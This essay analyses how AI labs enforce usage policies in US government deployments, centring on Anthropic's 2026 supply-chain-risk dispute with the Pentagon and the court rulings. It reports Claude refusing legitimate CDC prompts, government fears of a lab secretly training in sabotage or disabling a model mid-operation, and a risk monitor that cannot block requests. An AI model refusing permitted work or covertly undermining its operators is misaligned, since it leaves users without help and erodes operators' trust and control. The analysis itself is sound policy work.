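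None of these controls tests whether a use complies with the lab's policy. Suppose the analyst logs in with a valid account, opens a file she is allowed to read, and asks Claude to map the private contacts of everyone in it. The access controls and logging have worked and nobody has stolen anything, so there is no incident to report, even if Anthropic's policy forbids the request. If an outsider stole her password, that would trigger the incident-reporting procedure even if the outsider only asked for a harmless summary.

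The logs might still help enforce a lab's policy. A basic audit record may show only that the analyst called the model at 10:42, which is little help. The text of the request would be far more useful, but on Bedrock the customer chooses whether to log prompts and answers, and the logs go into the customer's own storage. Claude for Government gives an agency's administrators an audit log, and OpenAI's Compliance API lets federal customers retrieve records of their own use.

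Most people who can read such logs work for the government. They include the agency's administrators and security staff, and its inspector general, an internal watchdog with a legal right to the agency's records. A 2021 White House memorandum also told agencies to give relevant logs to the FBI and to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, on request. These readers look for intruders, waste or lawbreaking, which a breach of a supplier's policy may not involve. A lab could ask for a contractual right to have the inspector general check a sample of requests against the lab's policy, so that the lab would not see sensitive files. But the agency would have to agree, and it would have little reason to if it regarded the use as lawful.

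### Approval of a changed model

Government approval can also delay changes a lab makes for safety reasons. If Anthropic found that a model was too willing to help stalkers and trained a better one, it could offer the new model on its own service at once. But Anthropic says AWS authorises each Claude model separately in GovCloud, so agencies that need an approved model might have to keep using the old one until the new one is authorised.

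Under the older rules, a provider that wanted to make a significant change submitted a request, and agency officials had to consider it before the change went ahead. In February 2026 FedRAMP's board backed a move from requests to notifications, as MeriTalk reported. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out how the new system applies to AI:

- **Adding a model to an approved AI service.** This is an "adaptive" change as long as it doesn't expose federal data to a new service. The provider makes the change first and notifies its customers within 10 business days of finishing.
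- **Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way.** Examples are connecting a new outside service or training on federal data. This is a "transformative" change, and the provider must give notice at least 30 business days before it starts, send final plans at least 10 business days before, and report again afterwards.

Who runs the model therefore affects how fast a provider can replace it. AWS could probably add a new lab's model to Bedrock as an adaptive change, because the data would stay with AWS. A contractor whose program sends prompts to a lab's own service would probably have to treat a switch to another lab as a transformative change and wait about six weeks. In an emergency or security incident, a provider can act first and do the paperwork later, but it isn't clear that this would apply if a lab discovered that its model's refusals were weak.

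Services on the older route must follow the notification rules from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until June. That should remove much of the delay on FedRAMP's side, but the Pentagon's approval is separate, and AWS still has to install and test each model in GovCloud. AWS's documentation lists the models available there and their approval status separately. AWS (2026) announced in June that Claude Opus 4.8 was available in GovCloud, but an agency would have to check the approval list before using it for work that requires approval.

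### FedRAMP 20x and the labs' own certifications

GSA announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025 as a faster route to authorization. Providers submit evidence in a form that software can check repeatedly, such as proof that a security setting is switched on, instead of long written plans. In August 2025 FedRAMP began giving priority to chatbots for routine use by federal workers (FedRAMP 2025). To qualify, a service had to keep customers' data separate, be on sale through GSA's main purchasing schedule, and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. It also needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. The criteria did not cover the lab's usage policy or the lab's ability to enforce it.

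OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise became the first service on the priority list in September 2025 and was due to be certified at the Low level by early November. A government shutdown intervened, and FedRAMP lists the service as certified from 9 January 2026. In April OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, the connection through which other software uses its models, had reached Moderate. Nazzaro (2025) reported in *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* that Perplexity, an AI search company, was second on the list. Perplexity now has a Low certification.

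By late November 2026 OpenAI and Google were the leading labs with certifications of their own:

| Product | Whose certification covers it | Highest unclassified approval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API, federal versions | OpenAI | Moderate, under the 20x pilot |
| OpenAI's GPT models on Bedrock in GovCloud | AWS | High, levels 4 and 5 |
| Gemini for Government | Google | High through Google Cloud; also Low under 20x |
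| Claude for Government | Palantir | High |
| Claude on Bedrock in GovCloud | AWS | High, levels 4 and 5 |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | High, level 2 |
| Claude Enterprise | None yet | Moderate in process under 20x |

Google is a special case because it is both the lab and the cloud company. In April, xAI was seeking a High certification for its Grok models, with the Agriculture Department as its sponsor. In May, FedRAMP listed Grok for Government with no agency authorisations.

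### Does a direct certification weaken the clouds?

For work at the Moderate level, OpenAI's certification changes who controls the service as well as who holds the contract. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes a service that OpenAI owns and manages. OpenAI can therefore screen the analyst's request and close the agency's account itself. It also decides when agencies must switch to newer models, because the federal API carries only the latest family. It is less clear how much OpenAI's staff can read, because OpenAI runs this version with extra access restrictions.

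Agencies may still buy the service through Carahsoft, which resells software to the government. Carahsoft can handle the purchase without running the model, so reselling the service doesn't in itself let it see requests the way AWS can on Bedrock.

Cloud companies hold a stronger position in more sensitive work. AWS announced in *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT models had reached High and levels 4 and 5 through Bedrock in June 2026. OpenAI directs agencies with sensitive workloads to GovCloud or to ChatGPT Gov. An agency that moves from Moderate to High work may therefore move from OpenAI's supervision to Amazon's, even if the model and the usage policy stay the same.

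This may not change soon. FedRAMP planned to test a 20x version of the High level in late 2026 and open it formally in early 2027. But it expects this version to require considerable extra spending on needs that only the government has, and that "few commercial services will invest fully". Amazon, Google and Microsoft can spread that cost over hundreds of products, whereas a lab has to recover it from a few.

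Even a lab certified at the Moderate level may rent its computers from a cloud company. That company could stop the lab's whole government service by withdrawing the machines, but it would have no ordinary way to block one analyst, so it would have much less power over individual uses than AWS has on Bedrock.

None of this matters much until agencies adopt the direct service. In late November 2026, OpenAI's listing showed one agency authorisation. Six months earlier, the Palantir service that carries Claude for Government had six, plus 23 recorded reuses. Palantir's figures cover everything it hosts on that service, so they don't measure demand for Claude, but they suggest how much easier it is to sell to agencies through a platform they already use.

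## Claude in the Pentagon's classified clouds

Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, as Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, and it got there through Palantir. Agencies began using it that way in November 2024, according to the court ruling reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. That month, Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced that Claude would run inside Palantir's data analysis platform, hosted on AWS, in an environment approved for secret information (level 6).

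In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic trains for national security users. Claude for Government, the chat service in Palantir's FedRAMP environment, is a separate product. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov that June, it said the models refused less often when working with classified material. In July the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic now had a direct contract, but users still reached Claude Gov through partners' platforms.

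The most detailed public account of these deployments comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision in March 2026 to exclude it as a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin and dated 27 August, explains how Claude Gov works. Its technical findings rest mainly on sworn statements from two Anthropic executives, who had an obvious interest in showing that their company couldn't interfere with military systems. But the government, which operates those systems and had good reason to dispute the statements, produced no evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed model and stopped arguing that it could.

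### From hand-over to fixed copy

A deployment starts when Anthropic gives a finished model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the government contract. Anthropic then has no further part in putting the model on the network. Anthropic holds a Top Secret facility clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting. The clearance allows it to support classified projects but doesn't give it access to the running system.

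The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test the model's security and behaviour. Testers give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. For the analyst's job, they might use a file of invented intercepts and check whether the model summarises it as well as a trained human. Anthropic doesn't conduct or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

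Amazon Web Services and Google each own at least 10 per cent of Anthropic's stock, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), so on the Palantir route one of the testers may be a large shareholder in the model's developer. This makes the Pentagon's own evaluation the more important check.

Once the Pentagon approves the model, it runs as a fixed copy that doesn't learn from the analyst's requests. Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter or patch the model, or shut it down. To change how Claude behaves on the network, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon have to test before it replaces the old copy.

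Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified excluding Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government's records identified no technical means of doing so. By the time of the judgment, the government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

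The Pentagon kept access to its fixed copy of Claude after the business relationship ended. In late April 2026, almost two months after the exclusion, it could still use Claude in highly sensitive systems, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. It was working under older terms that both sides considered too restrictive, and it wasn't getting the latest updates. So the Pentagon mainly lost access to newer models. That loss grows with time, because the best model available one spring may be well behind its rivals by the next.

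### Risk scores that Anthropic cannot read

Anthropic's commercial service checks requests as they arrive and can sometimes intervene when it detects harmful activity. Claude Gov has a much weaker monitor, which scores prompts for risk and records the scores. It can't block a request or affect the model's answer, and Anthropic can't read the scores.

If the analyst asked Claude to map the private contacts of a few thousand Americans, the monitor might record high scores, but Anthropic would get no warning. An agency's security staff or inspector general could act on the scores if they had access to them, but the court's findings don't establish who, if anyone, reads them.

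The monitor's maker can't see the scores, possibly because they are themselves sensitive. A sudden cluster of high-risk prompts about explosives or a particular country could reveal what an agency is working on. Keeping the scores on the government's side protects that information, but it also means the monitor doesn't help Anthropic enforce its rules.

### Why the court called the policy "purely contractual"

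Those rules are looser for the Pentagon than for the public. By January 2026, the usage policy accepted by the Pentagon's platform partners allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and to carry out offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Two prohibitions remained throughout, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon system selects and attacks targets without human control.

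The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. If a platform partner broke the terms it had agreed to, Anthropic could complain, refuse to supply the next model, end the contract or go to court. But Anthropic would first have to find out about the breach, and most of the evidence would be classified and held by the organisations involved. Even if Anthropic ended the contract, the model would keep running until the operator removed it.

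Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. He treated this as a demand for an approval role in military decisions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

Both readings are understandable. Anthropic was offering to relax a rule it had no power to enforce. But for a commander who intended to comply with the contract, a required phone call could delay an operation as effectively as a technical lock.

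### Refusals that stay in the model

Judge Lin found that Anthropic couldn't enforce its policy by technical means. A month after her order, the appeals court in Washington seemed to contradict that finding. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld a separate exclusion of Anthropic under a different law. They found that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider the decision.

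The two findings concern different controls. The appeals court described refusals that Anthropic trains into a model before handing it over, which remain part of the model afterward. Judge Lin described what Anthropic can do to enforce its written policy after the handover. Such enforcement would require monitoring or the power to close an account.

| Control | Claude on Anthropic's own service | Claude Gov on a classified network |
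|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work as trained | Work as trained, with training adapted to national security users |
| Monitoring | Can detect harmful requests and sometimes stop them | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't read |
| Closing an account | Anthropic can do it | Only the agency or its operator can do it |
| Replacing the model | Anthropic decides | The Pentagon decides, after testing |

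A trained refusal is also a poor substitute for the written policy. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and Claude can often recognise a request for such help from its text. Mass surveillance is harder to recognise, because each request may look like ordinary intelligence work, and Claude can't reliably tell how many other requests there have been or whether the people concerned are American.

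Anthropic's broader training could lead Claude to refuse some of these requests anyway. The company trains its models on what it calls a constitution, a document of general principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom. Such principles can cover situations that no specific rule anticipated, but they also make refusals harder to predict. The Pentagon can reasonably worry about this even if Anthropic is acting in good faith, because an officer who relies on Claude needs to know beforehand which requests it will refuse.

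The tests before deployment should reduce this uncertainty, since they include the kinds of tasks the Pentagon intends to give the model, but they can't cover everything. A model might pass a thousand realistic exercises and then refuse in an unusual emergency because something in the request resembles what its training taught it to avoid. The government went further, claiming that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a future model in ways that would be hard to detect. Judge Lin answered that the government had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and that the Pentagon itself decides when to install a new version.

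The appeals court gave more weight to those future versions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied having any back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon couldn't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

The better argument that Anthropic retains some power over the Pentagon is that it decides what the next model will be like and whether to offer it, even though it has no control over the copy already in use. The Pentagon can reject the new model, but it would then fall behind. The same would be true of any lab whose models the Pentagon can't train itself, however accommodating the lab's contract.

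### The Centers for Disease Control

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The government's lawyers later repeatedly cited this as a reason to distrust Anthropic. But the CDC was using the general commercial model, not Claude Gov, so the episode shows little about how Claude behaves on classified networks.

The court's account doesn't include the prompts, but the likely cause is that a scientist studying how a dangerous pathogen spreads may ask much the same questions as someone who wants to spread it.

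When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with outside partners and the government to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited its work. In an email the government filed in court, the company described the issue as "now almost resolved". Nothing in the record suggests that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

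Anthropic heard about these refusals even though it supplied the agency through partners, as one would expect, since users usually complain when their work is blocked. When Claude helps with something the policy forbids, the user gets what they wanted and does not complain. A lab that depends on customer feedback will therefore hear much more about unnecessary refusals than about help that Claude should have refused. Over several versions, that could make the lab's models more permissive without anyone deciding to change the policy.

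### Contractors for the FBI and the Secret Service

In September 2025 the complaints were about the written policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models*, contractors working with federal law enforcement had asked Anthropic to allow some uses that its policy prohibited, including surveillance of US citizens, and the company refused. The policy also limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude, because those agencies conduct surveillance.

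The contractors asked first, presumably because they didn't want to build a product that would break the terms, so Anthropic didn't need to monitor anything. In this case the contractual limit worked well, and it reached federal agencies through intermediary companies. It would not have stopped a contractor that went ahead without asking.

Semafor's sources, government officials who spoke anonymously, suspected Anthropic of applying its policy selectively for political reasons and complained that vague wording let the company interpret its rules broadly. The charge of selective enforcement is hard to assess because Anthropic doesn't publish a list of the exceptions it grants, and the officials' account doesn't include a comparable request that it approved. Klyman's survey found that Anthropic already restricted surveillance in April 2024, before the Trump administration took office, so the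 rule itself can't have been a reaction to that administration, though Anthropic could still have applied it unevenly.

Anthropic's treatment of different agencies looked uneven from the outside. It allowed the Pentagon's partners to analyse foreign intelligence but refused law enforcement contractors who wanted to monitor people in the United States. The difference could be principled, since US law generally gives Americans more protection from their own government's surveillance than it gives foreigners abroad. An FBI contractor might still wonder why a private company should add limits to those that Congress and the courts have set.

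The complaint about vagueness has more support. The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington* also observed that the ban on "domestic surveillance" left room for interpretation. Suppose the FBI has a warrant for one suspect's phone and wants Claude to summarise the messages on it. Some people would call that surveillance and others reading evidence. A careful contractor has to ask Anthropic which it is, and the answer depends on the company's judgment. That gives Anthropic more influence than a precise rule would, but also makes the suspicion of favouritism hard to disprove.

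### The question about the Venezuela raid

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Axios reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The government later excluded Anthropic, and one of its reasons was what Anthropic had said to Palantir about the operation.

According to the government, an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid. A senior official told Axios that the executive raised it in a way that implied disapproval, because people had been shot. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of Claude that its contract with the prime contractor clearly allowed, during active military operations. In his view, this raised serious concerns that Anthropic might make its software stop working.

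Anthropic denied the official's account. A spokesperson told Axios that the company hadn't discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the Pentagon, and had discussed it with industry partners only in routine conversations on strictly technical matters. In court, Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The government doesn't dispute that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company didn't object to this use of its tools.

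Neither account is fully convincing. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic itself gave the appeals court press reports saying it had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Those reports are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's flat denial, although someone at Palantir might have taken a technical question from Anthropic as an objection. On the government's side, Michael's later court statement attributed the remark to an unnamed executive and identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use in question. Judge Lin noted that the record didn't show whether the concern was about Claude's ability to do the job, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else.

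The timing is unclear as well. According to the official quoted by Axios, the question was whether the military *had* used Claude, which suggests that the raid was over. But Michael said it came during "a time of active military operations", and the appeals court referred to a dispute about an ongoing operation overseas. A question asked after the raid couldn't have endangered it, though it might have made commanders worry about the next one.

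The two courts drew different conclusions from this thin evidence. Judge Lin found that one employee's question, followed by no action, gave no reason to expect sabotage. The appeals court thought the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. That uncertainty may have been sincere, but on Judge Lin's findings, Anthropic couldn't have switched off the copy of Claude on the Pentagon's network. The remaining danger was that Claude's training would make it refuse a task, and nobody appears to have reported a refusal during the raid.

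If an Anthropic executive did ask Palantir about the raid, it may have been because Anthropic had no other way to learn whether a customer was respecting its two prohibitions. Anthropic couldn't read the prompts or the risk scores, and the operation was secret. Palantir, as the contractor in the middle, could decline to answer and could also tell the Pentagon that Anthropic had asked. After what followed, other labs may well decide not to ask how their models are being used.

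## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the cloud companies' response

By the time of the Venezuela raid, the Pentagon and Anthropic had been arguing about contract terms for months. In autumn 2025 they began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Because of the dispute over those two, the government tried to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and military contractors. The government's widest order would have covered the cloud companies that sell Claude.

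### The two remaining limits

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic feared that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. It also believed that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

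The last point explains why the two sides couldn't settle on the word "lawful". Suppose the law lets an analyst read each of a million records, and Congress never worried about it because no agency had the staff to read them all. Claude could read them in a day. A contract that permits all lawful uses would permit this, which was one of the uses Anthropic wanted to prevent.

Anthropic also said that giving up the two limits would contradict its "deeply held values" and its founding purpose. Better test results might eventually resolve the worry about reliability but not this objection, so the Pentagon had some reason to doubt that the limits were temporary. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

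On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and, according to Anthropic's undisputed account, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause.

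Hegseth threatened to act in one of two ways if Anthropic refused. He might declare the company a supply chain risk and stop it working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, although the second implied that the Pentagon needed it. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

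### An order to agencies and a ban on contractors

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social, his social media platform, telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, and warned Anthropic of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during that period.

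Hegseth posted his own order on X a little over an hour later. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The ban took effect at once and had no exception for civilian work, but Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic later pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that this was contradictory, since the military would keep using Claude while forbidding its contractors to deal with the company that made it.

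The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign adversaries might tamper with equipment from a globalised computer industry. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic received notices on 4 March but, according to its appeals court brief (Anthropic, 2026), did not receive the section 4713 determination until 19 March.

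Michael, who had written the memorandum supporting the designation, was still negotiating. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the ban would have meant for the clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell both cloud services to the Pentagon and access to Claude. If they had taken Hegseth's post literally, they would have had to give up one of those businesses. The post's phrase "any commercial activity" would have covered civilian customers' use of Claude on Bedrock as well as defense contractors'. It would probably also have covered the computers that cloud companies rent to Anthropic, and perhaps the shares that Amazon and Google own in it.

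This would have given the government far more power over Anthropic than it had as a customer with an agreement worth at most $200 million. By acting through the cloud companies, the government could have taken away much of Anthropic's commercial market and part of its computing supply without passing a law against Claude. Amazon and Google, as Anthropic's shareholders and suppliers, had strong reasons to resist. A small defence contractor that used Claude to write software would have had much less reason to risk resisting.

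No law authorised the ban. Section 3252 covers certain sensitive systems and the technology that goes into them, and it doesn't let the secretary stop contractors from dealing with a supplier on unrelated work. Government lawyers eventually conceded that the ban had no statutory basis but wouldn't agree to an injunction against it, and one told the court that the Pentagon "will take action as needed". Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon, which has wide freedom to choose its contractors, could have enforced the ban by quietly declining to renew contracts with companies that ignored it.

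The threat still had some effect. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the orders meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

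### The clouds keep selling Claude

All three cloud companies announced in the first week of March that they would keep selling Claude for non-defence work. Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that the designation allowed Claude to remain available to customers other than the Pentagon, including through Foundry. Google said the designation didn't prevent it from working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. Amazon told AWS customers that they could keep using Claude for any work not associated with the Pentagon, and that it would help them move their Pentagon work to other models.

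The cloud companies followed the formal designation and disregarded Hegseth's broader post, but differences in their wording could matter to a contractor. Microsoft made an exception for one customer, the Pentagon, while Amazon made one for a type of work. An engineering firm that used Claude to design a part for the Pentagon would clearly fall within Amazon's exception. Under Microsoft's wording, it would be unclear whether the firm counted as an ordinary customer or as part of a defence project.

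Amazon's version is also hard to enforce. AWS can see the text of a request on Bedrock, but it may not be able to tell from the text which of the engineering firm's contracts the request is for. AWS would depend on the firm to separate its military work from the rest, just as a lab depends on its customers to follow a usage policy.

Government lawyers soon accepted much of the clouds' interpretation. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an account of the March proceedings in California, records three assurances they gave about the section 3252 designation and the related orders:

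- The designation would apply only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor to a Pentagon prime contractor on a specific project.
- Pentagon contractors could use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies.
- A contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for one of the Pentagon's national security systems, unless the Pentagon separately told it not to.

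The third assurance is surprisingly broad. If the danger was that Anthropic might secretly corrupt its model, code written by that model could carry the corruption into a weapons system. A rule that excluded Anthropic as a named subcontractor but let Claude write the code would give little protection. It would, however, spare the cloud companies a lot of trouble, because a company that rents Claude through Bedrock doesn't ordinarily make Anthropic its subcontractor on a military project.

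The Pentagon's instructions to its staff were stricter. In a memorandum in early March, its chief information officer applied the prohibition to all contracts with defence companies and ordered staff to write it into current and future ones. Such terms often reach smaller suppliers through flow-down clauses, which a prime contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. A lab uses the same method when it asks a contractor to pass on its usage policy, but the Pentagon can back the request with much more money.

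### Agencies switch Claude off

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of the president's post. The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its shared AI service for federal agencies, which removed them from every agency that used it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day. Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks for all the department's users, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude for Government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model.

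Other agencies targeted their contractors' use of Claude. An internal State Department message called for staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models.

An agency can quickly block a chatbot without help from Anthropic or AWS, but finding out which of the programs it bought use Claude takes longer. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that nobody had a complete list.

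Judge Lin suspended the president's order, the contractor ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, while the case continued. Her injunction didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and any agency could still lawfully change suppliers.

In April, Anthropic discussed its newer Mythos model with senior White House officials. NASA and the National Security Agency started using the model, according to news reports cited in the case. NASA had cut off at least some access to Claude weeks earlier. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose designation of Anthropic under section 4713 was still in force.

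### The government's case

The government's argument started from the military's dependence on its AI suppliers in wartime. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused Anthropic's request to suspend the section 4713 designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active military conflict. A unit that has built its intelligence work around Claude can't replace it quickly. If the unit learns during an operation that the supplier objects to the task, or that the model won't do it, people may die before the dispute is settled.

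The Pentagon also no longer trusted Anthropic to act in good faith. In his memorandum, Michael described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and because tests can't catch everything, a buyer has to rely partly on the maker's good faith. Michael wrote that the risk had grown in stages, as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought what he saw as an approval role in operations, took the argument to the press, and questioned a use of Claude during military operations.

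By the summer, government lawyers had dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed copy of its model, so their argument rested on what the company might secretly train into future versions. Any lab could do the same, so the government could distinguish Anthropic from the others only by its attitude.

The government also objected on principle to a supplier's veto. On this view, Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and the president and the secretary, not an unelected company, choose among the lawful options. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, made a moderate version of this argument. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of mission-critical AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses of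 its technology".

"Veto" overstates what Anthropic asked for, because the Pentagon could have bought another model for the two forbidden uses. But the objection is stronger if Claude is clearly the best model, or if it is already part of systems that would take months to rebuild. A contractual limit on Claude would then limit what the military can do for a while. The Pentagon could deal with this by keeping a second supplier ready, so it didn't obviously have to exclude Anthropic.

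Finally, the government said that its ordinary purchasing powers couldn't deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. The Pentagon can end its own contract with a supplier and still receive the supplier's product through another contractor. Judge Lin answered that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. But the rule she cited exempts commercial products sold off the shelf, and that exemption might well cover a contractor who rents Claude from a cloud company. The government's argument was therefore stronger than the judgment suggests, although Judge Lin also noted that Michael had never raised it in his memorandum.

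### The California judgment

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Her central finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memorandum, Michael repeatedly cited the company's public statements as a reason to distrust it. Officials had worked with the same usage limits for two years without recording a security concern, and they first threatened a designation after the argument became public.

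The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private, but Judge Lin found no proof of that. In another filing, government lawyers had written that the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She reasoned that signing therefore wouldn't have spared Anthropic, so its refusal to sign couldn't fully explain the punishment. The officials' own words are better evidence than this inference, which is clever but a little strained, because a signature might have restored some of the trust the Pentagon said it had lost.

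She also asked whether the government was acting as a customer or as a ruler. A government has more freedom to react to a contractor's speech when it is managing its own contracts. But the government had barred Anthropic from every agency and ordered private companies to stop dealing with the company, which no ordinary customer can do. The contractor ban therefore weakened the government's defence of its other measures.

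On due process, Judge Lin found that the government should have told Anthropic the basis for the designation beforehand and let it respond. Michael's main fear came from misunderstanding what Anthropic could do to a deployed model, and the company could have corrected this in a letter. The government hadn't shown that an emergency left no time for a response.

The judge read section 3252 narrowly. In that section, Congress defined a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. She took these words to describe covert attacks, and held that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term isn't carrying out such an attack.

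The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress and its own regulations required. Hegseth had to explain why less drastic measures wouldn't work, but he discussed none in his letters to Congress. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, when it should have come from the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence. Michael finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result.

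Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his authority under the separation of powers. Judge Lin granted the relief Anthropic sought, so the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive are no longer in effect, and agencies may not carry out the president's order. She refused to delay the injunction even for a week. But she emphasised that the Pentagon could still choose its AI suppliers and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

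### The appeals court's decision

Challenges under section 4713 go straight to the appeals court in Washington, so different judges considered the second designation. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

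The majority's decision rested largely on the wording of the 2018 law. The risk under section 4713 can come from "any person", whereas section 3252 requires an adversary. Both definitions start with sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, but section 4713 also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) recounts that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. The judges looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", since neither term requires a bad motive.

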